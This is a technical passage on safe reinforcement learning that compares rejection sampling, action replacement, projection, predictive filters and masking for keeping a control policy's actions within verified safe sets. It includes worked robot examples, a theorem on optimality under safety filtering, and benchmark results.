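The penalty weight is hard to choose. If it is too small, the policy keeps proposing forbidden actions, and if it is too large, the policy becomes overcautious. Hung and colleagues avoid tuning it by training one network for all weights at once. On two robot tasks, this network achieved a better combination of reward and valid proposals than networks trained with a single weight.

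After training, 72% to 100% of the policy's proposals were valid on average, depending on the task. The eight tasks included robot control, network traffic and bike sharing. On the four robot tasks with published times, a decision took 45 to 64 microseconds, compared with 67 to 180 for the next fastest method. The method also did better than its competitors on a network task with 20 action components.

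The constraints in these tasks are short formulas, such as a limit on the sum of the squared actions. A safety test based on reachable sets can take much longer than checking such a formula, and with rejection sampling the program must run the test on every proposed action. If 72% of proposals pass, the program needs about 1.4 tests per accepted action, so testing takes nearly 40% longer than if every proposal passed.

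Even when the average acceptance rate is high, there may also be states in which almost every proposal fails, and one such state is enough to stall the program. Hung and colleagues expect very low acceptance rates mainly early in training, before the policy has learned from the penalties. In testing, they corrected the remaining invalid actions by projection, so the published decision times do not measure how long repeated rejection could take.

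*Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) objects that the method needs fairly stable sets of allowed actions, and gives the example of a limit on how far an action may differ from the previous one, which moves the set at every step. Safe action sets also move, so although the robot's proposals all pass at (2, 2), the same policy may have almost no chance of passing at (5, 4.5) unless it has learned to change its aim near the wall.

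## Training with only part of the safe set: projection and replacement

A mask needs a description of the safe actions before the policy chooses one. In action replacement and action projection, the policy first proposes an action, then the program runs the safety test on it and corrects it only if it fails. If the policy proposes (−0.5, 0.2) for the robot at (5, 4.5), the action passes, and the rest of the pentagon doesn't matter. If learners can train well this way, they don't need a description of the whole safe action set.

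### Replacing an unsafe action

Replacement executes the proposed action a if φ(s, a) = 1 and otherwise executes another verified action ψ(s). Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two common choices for ψ(s), which are the action of a backup controller and an action drawn uniformly at random from the verified action set. They consider the backup controller the only feasible option when there is too little time to compute that set.

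The proof that the robot's triangle is invariant already includes a backup controller, which averages the actions for the three corners. At (5, 4.5), this controller gives an action of about (−0.1, −0.08), which the program can compute with a few multiplications and use in place of (1, 1).

Drawing a random safe action does not require a description of the set either. The program can test uniformly random actions until one passes. This takes 1.6 tests on average for the robot, because 64% of its actions are safe, and would take 12.5 if only 8% were. Unlike rejection sampling from the policy, this method does not slow down when the policy's actions fall far outside the safe set. A program with a time limit still needs a backup controller in case no action passes in time.

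Krasowski and colleagues also describe a compromise by Shao and colleagues, whose program tests several random actions near the rejected one and executes the closest that passes. If none passes, the backup controller takes over.

### Projecting to the nearest safe action

Projection solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ‖a′ − a‖²

subject to φ(s, a′) = 1

The components of the robot's proposed action (1, 1) add up to 2, which is 1.7 above the limit of 0.3. Subtracting 0.85 from each component gives the closest safe action, (0.15, 0.15). If the safe actions are defined by linear inequalities, including those from barrier functions, finding the closest safe action is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

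The program can project an action without first computing the safe action set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) puts the linear containment conditions for zonotopes directly into the projection problem. The solver looks for an action a′ together with a matrix Γ and a vector δ that prove the reachable set of a′ fits inside R. This problem has no unknown generator lengths, unlike fitting a whole zonotope of actions. The conditions are slightly too strict, so the result may be a little further from the proposed action than the nearest safe action is, but it is always safe.

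If the safe action set is not convex, several safe actions may be equally close to the proposed one. For a car heading straight for the middle of the parked van, shifts of −1.1 and 1.1 metres are equally close to the proposed shift of 0, and a tiny change in the proposal determines which one the projection returns. Markgraf and colleagues rule this out by assuming convex sets.

The projection problem must also have a solution in every state that the learner can reach. In their 2024 work on shields for continuous states and actions, Kim, Corsi and colleagues call this property realizability and check it in advance. Even when a solution exists, a solver may fail to find it. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors made some projection problems infeasible, so they recommend keeping an earlier solution or a backup controller ready.

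They also observed that repeated projection can reduce the learner's choices. If the robot takes the action (0.15, 0.15) and isn't pushed, it moves to (5.15, 4.65). The components of its next action must then add up to at most 0, so 50% of its actions are safe, down from 64%.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter combines projection with planning, so it does not need a large precomputed region. It needs only a small terminal set, in which a known controller can keep the system forever. For each proposal a, it looks for a plan of L actions that solves

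minimize ‖a(0) − a‖²

subject to safe predicted states at every step and s(L) in the terminal set

The system executes only a(0), and the filter plans again at the next step. If the solver finds no new plan, the system continues with the previous one until it reaches the terminal set or the solver succeeds again.

The cart from the earlier example starts at position 2.5, moves by at most 1 per step, and must be between 4 and 5 after two steps. Suppose that interval is the terminal set and the learner proposes a move of 0.2. The cart would then be at 2.7 and could get no further than 3.7 in the next step, so the filter changes the move to 0.5 and stores the plan (0.5, 1). If the solver fails after the first move, the cart executes the stored move of 1 and arrives at 4.

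The filter needs only one plan, so it can keep the later actions as unknowns in the problem it solves and doesn't have to describe every safe first action.

The guarantee requires each plan to work under every allowed disturbance, so the filter must plan with sets of possible states instead of single predictions. Krasowski and colleagues note that for fast systems, this robust planning is often limited to linear models. Moving obstacles also cause a problem, because the terminal set may then change with time, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to extend the method to this case while preserving the proof.

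### Finding the edge with tests alone

Projection and predictive filters need formulas that a solver can handle. Zhao, He and Liu, in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, need only a simulator that returns the next state for a given action. After a rejected proposal, their implicit safe set algorithm searches for the edge of the safe action set:

1. Choose several directions from the proposal.
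2. Test points at increasing distances in each direction until one passes, and drop any direction that leaves the range of allowed actions.
3. Repeatedly halve the interval between the last failure and the first success.
4. Execute the safe point closest to the proposal.

One direction from the robot's proposal, (1, 1), might be straight left. The action fails at distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but passes at 2, where it is (−1, 1). Halving the interval between 1 and 2 ten times locates the edge, at (−0.7, 1), to within 0.001, which brings the total to 14 tests. This point is 1.7 away from the proposal, while the nearest safe action, (0.15, 0.15), is only 1.2 away, so the result depends on the choice of directions.

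If no direction leads to a safe action, the program repeats the search from random starting points. When the safe set has several separate pieces, the search may skip a thin one because its steps get larger as it proceeds. This leaves the learner with fewer actions to choose from but doesn't make it unsafe, because the program executes only actions that have passed the safety check.

Zhao and colleagues base their test on a safety index, which resembles a barrier function with the sign reversed. The index rises when the robot gets closer to an obstacle or approaches it faster. An action passes the test if it lowers the index by a set amount or brings it to zero or below. Zhao and colleagues derive a rule for choosing the index's constants so that some action always passes. Their proof assumes that there are no random disturbances, that time steps are vanishingly short and that at most one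 obstacle is critical at any moment. If φ were the test instead, the same search would also cover disturbances, because the executed action would have passed φ.

The algorithm was tested on a robot with two control inputs in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. It had no violations in any task and earned about 95% of the reward of earlier safe-learning methods, which did violate the limits. It also had no violations on a four-legged robot with 12 control inputs.

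| Search directions | Reward, relative to 10 directions | Computing time, relative to 10 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 51% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Searching in more directions finds safe actions closer to the proposed action, and this clearly improved the reward in this task. The reward stopped improving beyond ten directions. Running the simulator took about 98% of the computing time.

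Walter and colleagues' orthogonal approximation also searches the set along a single line, but it takes the midpoint of the segment inside the set as a centre. For the proposal (1, 1), the line enters the robot's pentagon at (0.15, 0.15) and leaves it at (−1, −1). The midpoint is (−0.425, −0.425), which is also the centre of the largest box. For the proposal (1, 0), the line runs from (0.65, −0.35) to (0, −1), and the midpoint is (0.325, −0.675). The centre therefore changes with the proposal. Finding it takes one quadratic and one linear program, whereas the fitted centre requires a conic program, which takes more computation.

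### Many proposals, one action

The main objection to projection is that the learner cannot tell from the results which of several unsafe proposals was closest to being safe. The robot's proposals (0.3, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) all become (0.15, 0.15), so they lead to the same next states and rewards. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

The problem is worse at corners of the safe action set. When the robot is at (0, 0), both components of its action must be at least 0.1. Projection changes every proposal with both components below 0.1 to (0.1, 0.1), and these proposals make up 30% of all the robot's actions.

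How much this harms learning depends on where the program puts the projection. One option is to build it into the policy as a final layer and differentiate through it. Near (1, 1), the derivative of the projected action with respect to the proposal is the matrix

[ 0.5  −0.5 ]
[ −0.5  0.5 ]

which turns the direction (1, 1) into zero. Suppose the best action is (−0.2, −0.2), inside the pentagon. At the executed action (0.15, 0.15), the reward rises in the direction (−1, −1), but multiplying by the matrix gives zero, so the policy keeps proposing (1, 1). If the best action were (0.5, −0.2), on the edge, the reward would rise in the direction (1, −1), and the matrix would leave this direction unchanged. The loss of signal therefore does most damage when the best action lies inside the safe set.

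The other option is to treat the projection as part of the environment. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the long-term reward of an action. A perfect critic would give (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) the same value, so the policy would again get no signal in that direction. But real critics are inexact, and their value estimates usually have some slope between the two actions, which can help the policy improve.

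Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same with either option. For algorithms whose critic estimates the value of states only, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), every update is also identical. The choice matters for algorithms such as TD3, which use the critic's gradient to update a policy that outputs a single action.

Replacement loses more information than projection. A backup controller gives the same action for every unsafe proposal in a state, so a perfect critic would assign them all the same value. The learner can still find out that safe proposals earn more than the backup action, but not which direction to move to reach them.

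Walter and colleagues, whose algorithm differentiates through the simulator, saw the effect of aliasing on a quadrotor. The average total reward was −157 without protection, −251 with the ray mask and −333 with projection. On a pendulum with a single action component, projection removes the whole gradient for unsafe proposals, and two of ten runs with projection failed, compared with one without protection. But projection did better than the ray mask in some cases. With PPO on the household energy system, projection averaged −2,293 and the ray mask averaged −339,006, although projection's average leaves out three failed runs.

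### Restoring the learning signal

A simple remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the program corrects an action:

w‖a − a′‖²

With w = 0.5, the penalty is 0.72 for the proposal (1, 1) and 0.12 for (0.5, 0.5), so the learner can distinguish them again. This works when the projection is part of the environment. If the projection is inside the policy, the penalty has to bypass the projection's derivative, and Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to do this.

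One method adds the squared distance directly to the quantity the policy minimizes. This pulls unsafe proposals towards the edge of the safe set but no further, since the distance is zero inside the set. The method also ignores corrections at later steps. The other method, which they propose, trains an extra critic to predict the sum of all future penalties for each proposal. Because this penalty critic accounts for later corrections, it can also move proposals into the interior of the set.

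They tested these remedies on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a robot among obstacles and a household energy system. The table gives the average total reward with TD3 over seven training runs. For each remedy, it shows the result for the best of four values of w.

| Method | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Obstacles | Energy system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection in the environment | −11.52 | −49.43 | −34.20 | −16.11 |
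| … with reward penalty | −13.23 | −42.81 | −32.73 | −18.71 |
| Projection in the policy | −10.52 | −66.34 | −51.33 | −26.45 |
| … with distance term | −8.06 | −49.34 | −26.10 | −13.57 |
| … with penalty critic | −7.47 | −44.34 | −31.02 | −12.59 |

Without a remedy, projection in the policy did much worse on every task except the pendulum, and several runs did not converge. Each remedy fixed this. The penalty critic was better on the two balancing tasks and the energy system, where the same actions are often good for both safety and reward. The distance term was better on the tasks with obstacles, where the shortest route passes close to them and the best safe action is usually on the edge of the safe set.

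The comparison somewhat favours the remedies, since each had four attempts and the basic versions had one each. Many of the differences are also smaller than the variation between test runs, which had a standard deviation of about 20 in the obstacle task. Training took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long with differentiation through the projection as with the projection left in the environment, partly because the implementation used general-purpose software. The reward penalty added almost no time.

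The reward penalty changes the task, so it can make performance worse. On the energy system, even the best setting lowered the reward, although it cut corrections from about 17 to 3 per test run. On the obstacle task, A2C scored −19.46 without a penalty and −50.22 with w = 1. Corrections also rose from 57 to 100 per run, although the penalty is meant to reduce them. On the pendulum, however, A2C improved from −177.09 to −24.58 with a penalty, and to −7.06 with the distance term.

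### Whether correction changes the best policy

Even if learning under correction is slower, the best policy might still be within reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, prove that it is, under certain assumptions. Their result covers any filter F that turns a proposal into an executed action, provided that

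- F(s, a) is always a safe action, and
- F(s, a) = a whenever a is safe.

If a policy comes within ε of the best possible long-term reward when it acts through the filter, then the policy and filter together also come within ε of the reward of the best policy that is always safe.

The filter ensures that every executed action is safe, so no filtered policy can achieve a higher return than the best safe policy. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged, so its return is the same with or without the filter.

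The second half of the argument requires the filter to permit every safe action. Oh and colleagues define "safe" relative to the largest possible safe region, so the filter must also allow actions that a smaller verified region would rule out. The filter can replace an unsafe action with any safe one, including a backup controller's. The theorem also assumes that training starts inside the region, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time. A predictive filter that falls back on a stored plan does not quite meet these assumptions, because its output depends on that plan as well as on the current state and proposed action.

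The theorem covers only a perfect filter, although the abstract describes the filter as "sufficiently permissive", and it does not bound the loss from blocking some safe actions. The same argument shows that, with an imperfect test φ, a learner with replacement can do as well as the best policy that uses only verified actions. The learner must be able to try each of these actions, but the program never has to list or describe them. An inner approximation, by contrast, can exclude verified actions that the best policy needs.

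How much a blocked action matters depends on the task. Suppose the robot at (5, 4.5) has to travel along the slanted edge towards (10, 0). A cautious test that rounds the disturbance up to ±0.2 lowers the limit on a1 + a2 from 0.3 to 0.1, but the robot can still take (1, −0.9) and move right at full strength. By contrast, the largest box of safe actions limits a1 to 0.15.

The theorem concerns the best policy, not how quickly a learner finds it, so it is compatible with the objection about lost learning signals. It also shows that an algorithm that converges on every problem with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards will converge with the filter, but deep reinforcement learning algorithms generally have no such convergence proof.

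Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks: reaching a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and driving fast around a circle between walls. They used two imperfect filters. The first simulated each proposed action followed by a backup policy, and accepted the action if the car reached a known safe state, such as a stop, in time. It had no violations with five random seeds. The second used a neural network's estimate of safety and had some violations, though fewer than two standard methods without a filter. The learners with filters earned at least as much reward as those without, and the first filter led to clearly higher reward on the circle task.

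These results show that imperfect filters do not always reduce performance, but two tasks are too few to show how permissive a filter has to be. The violation counts also cover only the driving policy's training. The backup policy and the safety estimate came from earlier reinforcement learning in a simulator, so this method does not by itself make learning safe from the first trial on a real car.

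### The 2023 benchmark and later masks

Krasowski and colleagues (journal version 2023) compared replacement, projection and masking on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks where their unprotected learners kept breaking the limits. All three methods used the same safe region. The five algorithms were TD3, SAC, deep Q-networks (DQN, which learn a value for each action on a finite list), PPO with continuous actions and PPO with discrete actions.

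On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average across the five algorithms and needed far fewer interventions than projection, even though it loses more of the learning signal. This may be because random replacements effectively penalize unsafe proposals. A random safe action is usually worse than a good one, while projection may turn an unsafe proposal into a nearly optimal action and give the policy little reason to change. Random replacements also explore the interior of the safe set, whereas projection tries actions on the edge disproportionately often.

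The researchers also varied what the learner records after a correction. Recording the proposal with a penalty gave the best results for both replacement and projection, and these learners outperformed the average of the unprotected ones. A constant penalty was enough. Recording the executed action instead of the proposal helped projection but harmed replacement. The harm was clearest with PPO, which is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy, because a random replacement may be an action that the policy would hardly ever have chosen.

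The replacement method in the main comparison drew actions from the whole computed set of verified actions, so its results are only indirect evidence that one safe action is enough. The backup controller provides more direct evidence, and with a penalty it was among the best methods in the benchmark. Krasowski and colleagues also summarize an energy-management study by Ceusters and colleagues in which a backup controller led to better performance than random safe actions.

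Masking did worse partly because the benchmark used a very simple mask for continuous actions, a box with the same centre as the set of all actions. For the robot at (5, 4.5), this kind of box covers only 3.5% of the safe actions. The better masks in *Excluding the Irrelevant* later beat random replacement on two of four tasks. The paper links this advantage to safe sets that are not too small, although the walking robot is an exception.

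On the two quadrotors, the later masks performed only as well as replacement. Using a backup controller there would have avoided computing a set at every step, because the program would only have had to test each proposed action.
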